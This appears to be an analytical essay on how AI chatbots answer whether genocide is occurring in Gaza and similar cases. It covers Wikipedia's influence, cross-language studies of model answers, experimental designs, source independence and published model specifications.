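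The Rohingya case worked as a test only until the International Court of Justice gave its judgment on whether Myanmar had committed genocide. A model with an earlier training cut-off and no search could not have been repeating the court's ruling. But it could have been repeating UN investigators or the US government, who had already used the word "genocide".

The remaining titles take no position on genocide. "Holodomor" is a Ukrainian name for the famine, and "Tigray War" refers to the whole conflict, so a model that gives a verdict on either must have learned it from something other than the title. Someone testing for Wikipedia's influence on answers about Tigray would also have to read any separate article about the genocide allegation.

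Six events are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in age, fame and how much has been written about them. A model could follow the courts on Srebrenica, where there are decades of judgments and scholarship, and still rely on Wikipedia for Gaza, where no court has decided. The test is better at ruling out that models always repeat Wikipedia's titles than at explaining any single verdict.

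### Comparing answers across languages

Wikipedia's language editions differ on the conflict, so a chatbot whose answers in each language match that language's edition may be copying Wikipedia. But Hebrew, Arabic and English newspapers also differ, and the chatbot may have learned from those instead.

The most relevant experiment concerns deaths in airstrikes, not genocide. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflict. They asked GPT-3.5, without search, how many people had died in each strike. They repeated each question 50 times in each language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish strikes.

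The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points), and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. It did this 50 times in Hebrew and 7 times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern.

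Comparing the two conflicts rules out a simple explanation based on how much text exists in each language. The estimates were higher in the language of the people under attack in both conflicts, although Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew and Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

Answers in Arabic also mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as those in Hebrew, and dead children six times as often. Answers in Hebrew used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as those in Arabic. Such differences could affect a genocide verdict, because the deaths of civilians and children are part of the argument about intent, but Steinert and Kazenwadel did not test whether they do.

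To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply repeating the local press, the researchers searched Arabic news reports from the day of each strike and the three days after it. GPT-3.5's Arabic estimates were significantly higher than the numbers in those reports, while the reports closely matched the database's figures from international media. The researchers think the model mixed up events, giving death tolls from better-known attacks or running totals for a whole war.

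The researchers found a Turkish-language news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes. When asked about Turkish attacks on Kurds, GPT-3.5 often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021 instead. A lack of reporting may therefore explain the evasive answers better than false figures in the press do.

An answer can lean the same way as a country's media without repeating anything those media published, and the same could happen with Wikipedia. If a model is more cautious about genocide in Hebrew than in Arabic, and Hebrew Wikipedia is also more cautious, the match alone does not show that the model copied Hebrew Wikipedia.

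Newer models' answers also change with language. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Answers in Russian named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio, alone or with others, 85% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other languages. Across all the disputes, asking in the language of a claimant's country raised the odds of the answer naming that person by about 80%. Only 4.6% of answers presented a single inventor as settled fact, so most models acknowledged the dispute in every language but mentioned different people. The equivalent for Gaza would be a model that takes no position in any language but quotes Israeli officials in Hebrew and Palestinian groups in Arabic.

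War and propaganda can produce similar differences. Euronews (2026) describes research on the Russia-Ukraine war by the Policy Genome project, which found that the language of a question affected how likely chatbots were to repeat disinformation. The project used only seven questions, including whether Russia's massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. Tone can also change without the facts changing. *High-Risk Memories?*, the audit of answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, found that the share of answers that drew a moral lesson varied substantially with the language. An investigator should therefore compare verdicts on the five-step scale, not how sympathetic the answers sound.

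Two changes would make the language test more informative. First, the investigator could ask in Hebrew but request the answer in English, and then do the reverse. This would help separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's, which Guey and colleagues could not do because their models almost always replied in the language of the question. Second, the investigator could look for a language in which Wikipedia and the main newspapers disagree, because copying Wikipedia and following the press would lead to different verdicts there. The investigator should keep search off or record every page the chatbot fetches, because chatbots often fetch English Wikipedia for questions in other languages.

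### Removing Wikipedia or changing its title

The most direct test is to change the source and see whether the verdict changes. With search on, the investigator asks the same question many times, blocking Wikipedia in half of the runs. The blocked and unblocked runs should be in random order, so that an update to the chatbot is unlikely to affect only one half.

Other sites copy Wikipedia's text, so blocking wikipedia.org is not enough. RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages for training models, excludes everything from wikipedia.org. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it, copied from other websites, and the knowledge of models trained on it most closely matched the Wikipedia of around January 2020. The investigator should therefore also discard any page that shares long passages with the article.

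Blocking Wikipedia also lets another page take its place. The verdict may stay the same if that page is an Amnesty report, or become more cautious if it is a news agency report. The test therefore measures Wikipedia's effect relative to its replacement. Blocking a different encyclopedia in a third set of runs would show whether removing any prominent page has a similar effect.

A simpler version uses no search. The investigator gives the model the same text under two titles, "Gaza genocide" in half of the runs and "Gaza genocide accusation" in the other half, and asks the same neutral question. Since the text is identical, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the title. The investigator can also vary the opening sentence, so that one version states genocide as fact and the other attributes the charge to those who make it. Comparing the four combinations would show whether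 the opening sentence affects the answers more than the title does, which seems likely.

Some of the difference may come from changing any words at all, as Abboud and colleagues found when they reworded only an opening line. A third title, such as "Genocide in Gaza", could serve as a control that changes the wording but not the meaning. If it changes verdicts as much as "Gaza genocide accusation" does, the word "accusation" has no special effect.

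This experiment can prove that a title can influence a model, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, when the model may never see the page or may see it among ten others. Blocking Wikipedia in a search also cannot rule out that the model learned its answer from Wikipedia in training.

### How many runs are enough

The following numbers are invented. A chatbot states genocide as fact in 62 of 100 runs with Wikipedia allowed, and in 50 of 100 runs with it blocked. The gap is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be chance. The standard error of the gap measures how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment:

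√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7 points.

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −2 to 26 points. The result is therefore compatible with a large effect, no effect, or a small effect in the other direction. It would be wrong to report either that Wikipedia caused 12% of the verdicts or that it had no influence.

With 400 runs in each half and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the interval narrows to about 5 to 19, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Quadrupling the runs only halves the uncertainty, so it helps to choose the number in advance. If the true rates were 62% and 50%, about 265 runs in each half would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

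All of this applies to one prompt. Four hundred runs of "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" show precisely how the chatbot answers that question, but almost nothing about how it would answer "What has happened in Gaza since October 2023?" The second question might lead the chatbot to fetch different pages or leave out the word "genocide", and more runs of the first question would not reveal whether it does.

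A better use of the same 800 runs is to write ten questions and ask each 40 times with Wikipedia allowed and 40 times with it blocked. Suppose the gaps for the ten questions average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is then 15 / √10, or about 4.7 points. With only ten questions, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 1 to 23 points. This is wider than the interval for a single prompt, but it gives evidence about similar questions that nobody has tried yet.

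The large audits also allow for dependence between answers. Abboud and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole scenario templates, because pairs of prompts built from one template are not independent. Guey and colleagues had 75,896 answers but only 21 disputes, and they clustered their standard errors by dispute. They estimated an 80% increase in the odds, with a 95% interval from 33% to 143%, which is wide for a study with so many answers.

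## When relying on Wikipedia is justified, and what an answer should show

A chatbot could be right to take its verdict on Gaza directly from Wikipedia if Wikipedia offers the best available summary of the evidence. Knowing that a verdict came from Wikipedia is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust it. That decision also depends on how reliable Wikipedia is on the question and how much of the underlying evidence the answer shows.

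### The case for deferring to Wikipedia

The argument for deference has three premises:

1. Wikipedia summarises reliable sources and gives each view weight according to its standing in them.
2. Its editors argue in public, so anyone can find a mistake and challenge it.
3. A chatbot has no better summary to hand.

If all three are true, a chatbot should use Wikipedia's wording unless it has a specific reason to doubt it, much as a student relies on a good textbook.

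The usual objection to the first premise is that agreement among editors is not agreement among experts, since editors need no qualification in law or history. Wikipedia's own rules also limit what a majority can decide. In a statement reproduced in a draft article for The Signpost, Jimmy Wales reminded editors that the neutrality policy is "non-negotiable" and that their consensus cannot override it. One editor replied that the wording had taken "dozens of hours of discussion" and many formal consultations. That is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is correct.

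A better reply is that editors only have to report what experts think, and anyone can check whether they have done it well. Someone who doubts the article's claim of an "increasing consensus" among scholars can read the scholars cited in the footnotes. The first premise holds where such a check succeeds, but then the cited sources deserve the trust, and the editors' agreement only helps readers find them.

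Critics also point out that a title follows common usage and is not a legal finding. This is a good objection to a chatbot that infers a verdict from the words "Gaza genocide", but a weaker one to a chatbot that relies on the article's opening sentence, which has asserted genocide since at least November 2025. However, the article is vague about the kind of finding involved. According to its introduction in late 2026, UN bodies, scholars and human rights groups had recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense". A historian with a broad concept of genocide could be right to use the word even if the International Court of Justice later cleared Israel under the Genocide Convention. A chatbot that shortens the passage to "recognised as genocide" leaves out the only hint that these bodies may have applied different tests.

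The second premise is true of Wikipedia but much less helpful to a chatbot's users. Someone reading the article can open its discussion page and find Wales's complaint and the replies to it, while a chatbot's user may see only the disputed sentence. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) warns that once a claim is on Wikipedia it can become an established fact. The short news item offers no evidence for this, but the worry is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a sentence without its context. Defenders can answer that newspapers and think tanks rarely publish their internal arguments. That makes Wikipedia more open than they are, but users benefit only if the chatbot mentions the dispute, which it could do in a single clause.

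The third premise is weakest for a chatbot with search, because it can open the court's orders and the UN commission's report itself. But chatbots misread such documents, as GPT-5.4 and Grok did with the court's January 2024 order. Wikipedia's introduction avoids that mistake by just listing the measures the court ordered. A chatbot can use Wikipedia to learn which bodies have reached a finding, then check each finding against the original document. It will have to rely more on Wikipedia's summary for events with few accessible sources.

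Relying on Wikipedia is therefore easiest to justify where the main authorities have settled the question. Human Rights Watch notes that Myanmar cannot appeal the judgment against it, so a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia's label for the Rohingya genocide is unlikely to mislead anyone. On Gaza, Wikipedia is a reasonable source for the date of a court order or the name of a case, but a much weaker one for whether genocide has occurred, because its editors and critics disagree about whether the article should answer that in Wikipedia's own voice.

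But if a chatbot stopped deferring whenever somebody objected, any determined group could remove a well-supported finding by complaining about it. Its decision to defer should depend on whether qualified people who have examined the evidence still reject the label.

### Counting one source four times

Consider this invented answer:

> A UN commission, a leading newspaper, a human rights group and Wikipedia all say that Israel intended to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza, at least in part.

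Suppose a reader opens the four links and finds the following.

| Linked page | What it relies on | New evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|
| UN commission's report | Witnesses, documents and officials' statements | Yes |
| Newspaper story | The commission's press conference | None |
| Rights group's statement | Quotations from the commission's report | None |
| Wikipedia article | The newspaper story and the commission's report | None |

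All four links in the answer depend on one source, the commission. The newspaper, the rights group and Wikipedia repeat its finding without confirming it.

A little probability shows how much this can matter. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence *E* on the odds that a claim *H* is true:

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

Suppose the reader starts at even odds that genocidal intent existed, and the commission is three times as likely to find intent if it existed as if it did not. The commission's report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A reader who treats all four links as independent and equally strong would multiply by three four times, reaching 81 to 1, or almost 99%. The last three links should not change the odds, because those pages would have repeated the commission's finding whether or not it was correct.

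If the rights group had also interviewed its own witnesses, its statement would add new evidence. With a ratio of 1.5 for that evidence, the odds would rise from 3:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82%. All these ratios are invented, and nobody can measure them precisely for Gaza, but the size of the error does not depend on the exact figures.

The real findings on Gaza are less repetitive than the ones in this example. Amnesty International published its conclusion nine months before the UN commission, so it cannot have copied the commission's. The two may still share evidence, such as casualty figures and officials' speeches. If so, the commission could catch a mistake in Amnesty's reasoning, but both could be misled by the same faulty evidence. An answer that cites both bodies therefore has two separate judgements that may rest on the same facts.

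Denials need the same scrutiny. An answer might cite Israel's Foreign Ministry, a politician who repeats its statement and the Hanover Institute, which Israel paid for. All three links give the Israeli government's position.

A reader can trace each claim in an answer through its footnotes and attributions to someone who examined the evidence directly. Links that lead back to the same investigation count as one source. Pages that give no source for the claim cannot count as independent support, because nobody can tell where the claim came from.

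### Three ways of answering

When asked whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, a chatbot can state the claim as fact, attribute it to named bodies, or make its own judgment by applying the legal test to the evidence.

The best argument for stating a label as fact is that attribution can make a well-established finding look doubtful. "Many historians believe that the Holocaust happened" is true but suggests that competent historians disagree. ADL's *AI Chatbots*, a test of models from the GPT-3.5 era, argues that "Did the Holocaust happen?" should get a factual answer, whereas "Is a dog a better pet than a cat?" has no right answer. The test did not include the question of whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. That question fits neither category well, because the answer depends on intent, which is disputed, rather than on taste.

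Critics object that stating genocide as fact prejudges a pending case. A chatbot is unlikely to influence the judges, but it could leave readers thinking that the court has already decided. Defenders can reply that courts are slow and are not the only ones entitled to use the word. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* dates the start of the case against Myanmar to November 2019, seven years before the judgment. Anyone who waited for the court would have avoided calling the treatment of the Rohingya genocide for those seven years. The objection is strongest against the claim that Israel is legally responsible for genocide, and much weaker against a historian's use of a broader concept. A chatbot can partly address the objection by adding that the court has not ruled.

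An attributed statement, such as "A UN commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide," stays accurate whatever the court decides. It also lets readers see who made the finding and decide how far to trust them.

Those who oppose constant attribution argue that it treats a settled matter as open. NationofChange quotes an editor who objected that, if Wikipedia weighed all voices equally, its article on the Earth would have to call the planet's shape "under debate". The 42 organisations that wrote to Wikipedia's editors and the Wikimedia Foundation's board argued that Wales's approach could also legitimise denial of the Holocaust and the Armenian genocide.

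These comparisons vary in strength. Flat-earthers have no scientific support, whereas some historians who study genocide reject the charge against Israel. Holocaust deniers dispute that the killings happened, while many people who reject the genocide label for Gaza accept that Israel has killed large numbers of civilians. One example in The Signpost is Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, who cited those deaths as evidence of war crimes but not of genocide.

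The Armenian comparison is harder to dismiss. Turkey's government also accepts that many people died but disputes the intent. Attributing the claim of genocide there, instead of stating it as fact, is misleading because scholars overwhelmingly agree. Those who want to state genocide in Gaza as fact therefore need to show that scholars agree to a similar extent. Wikipedia's phrase "increasing consensus" describes less complete agreement.

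Wales's proposed sentence is a useful test of attribution. It would have reported that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. An editor asked him why the views of "obviously partisan" governments should count equally with those of the UN and human rights scholars. He replied, "Because that's what neutrality demands," and pointed out that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue. But under the policy he was defending, editors should represent sources "fairly, proportionately". The debate among governments is therefore a good reason to report their positions, but not to give them equal weight.

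The editor called the UN and human rights scholars "largely impartial", which is also in dispute. Israel's Foreign Ministry accused the commission's authors of "serving as Hamas proxies". A chatbot can name the commission and explain what evidence it used without endorsing either description.

Wales made a better suggestion in the same statement, which was to separate factual reporting on conduct and casualties from the legal characterisation. A chatbot could state in its own voice what is well documented about the war and attribute the label. For example:

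> A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Amnesty International and the Israeli group B'Tselem had already reached the same conclusion. Israel denies it and describes the war as a fight against Hamas. Some historians, including Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf, also reject the charge. The International Court of Justice has not ruled on the charge.

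This is much longer than Wales's sentence, and people on either side could still complain about who it leaves out. But it names the bodies that made the finding, so readers can look up each one.

Applying the legal test directly is most useful when someone asks for the chatbot's own assessment. The chatbot would go through each element of the Convention's definition, so readers could see where they disagree with its reasoning. On Gaza, the hardest element would be intent, where the chatbot would have to identify any conduct that Israel's stated war aims cannot explain.

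Another attraction is consistency, because a chatbot can apply the same test to Gaza, Xinjiang and Darfur. The ADL ran a similar comparison, asking five chatbots whether Israel is a terrorist state and whether Hamas is a terrorist organisation. Only Copilot and DeepAI gave both questions the same type of answer. But the ADL compared how much detail the answers gave, and similar answers are fair only if the evidence is similar too. A consistent test for genocide should apply the same standard to every case, even if the verdicts differ.

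The main objection is that a chatbot is badly placed to act as a judge. It cannot question witnesses or demand secret military orders, and most of what it knows comes from reports whose writers have already reached a verdict. It may present their conclusion as its own reasoning. It could also misuse the Myanmar judgment as a template. According to Outlook India, Article 59 of the court's statute makes a judgment binding only on the parties to that case, although its reasoning can still persuade judges in later ones.

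An answer that gives the chatbot's own assessment should also make clear whether a claim of genocide means "more likely than not" or "proven to the court's standard". If a chatbot estimates a 70% chance that Israel has genocidal intent, "likely genocide" would be a fair summary of that estimate, but the court could still rule for Israel because its standard of proof is much stricter.

For a general question about Gaza in late 2026, the best default is to say who reached each conclusion, because readers need to know that investigators have found genocide and that the court has not decided. A chatbot can add its own assessment if the user asks for one. On the Rohingya, it can state the genocide as fact and cite the court.

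### What the developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and generally to discuss moral questions without taking a stance. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. A model asked "Is genocide justified?" should clearly answer that it is wrong.

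Whether genocide is justified is a different question from whether Israel is committing it. The closest rule, which covers topics with several perspectives, says models should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Like Wikipedia's neutrality policy, this rule does not specify whose acceptance counts, and a view can be common among governments but have little support among scholars. Likewise, "reliable sources" could mean a court order, a newspaper or Wikipedia.

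The rules are clearer about evasion. OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics and selectively leaving out viewpoints among the ways a model could improperly steer a user. A flat refusal to discuss genocide in Gaza would therefore conflict with the Model Spec, but a model could comply by setting out the findings and objections without choosing between them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override. A user who asks for the strongest case that Israel is committing genocide may therefore get a one-sided answer, which doesn't show how the model usually answers the question. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but a business that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model can give it other instructions.

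These rules are also an unreliable guide to what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind new rules or teach behaviour that conflicts with them. If ChatGPT gives a one-sided answer about Gaza, a user can cite the published rules to argue that this is a fault, but cannot use them to determine what caused it.

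OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions that wrongly assume a ruling against Israel. The notes also refer to other small edits but mention no change to the rules on contested topics.

*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' rules, describes how Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution" of behavioural principles. That description is too general to show how Claude should answer a question about genocide.

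For Google and xAI, a European code of practice may be useful. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists both companies as signatories, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories must provide a specification of the principles their models should follow, the topics they should refuse and the system prompt, but they may not have to publish it. OpenAI's rules on contested topics may not apply to Claude, Gemini or Grok.

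### A checklist for one answer

1. **Which standard does the answer apply?** It should be clear whether "genocide" means the crime in the Convention or a broader scholarly concept. An answer that argues only from the number of deaths has not applied the legal test, because it has left out intent.

2. **Who made the finding, and when?** Look for a named body and a date. "Experts agree" and "the UN says" are too vague to check. Then see whether a court or investigator has reported since that date.

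3. **Do the links support the answer?** Open each one and find the relevant passage. Check that the chatbot has not turned an accusation into a fact or a court's provisional order into a final ruling.

4. **Does the answer state dissent fairly?** It should give the best reasons on the other side, from named people who have studied the evidence where such people exist. A government's denial alone may understate the dissent, while a bare "some agree and some disagree" may overstate it.

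5. **Are the sources independent?** Trace each link to whoever examined the evidence, and count links that lead to the same investigation once. If two investigations used the same evidence, treat them as separate judgements of it, not as separate proof of the facts.
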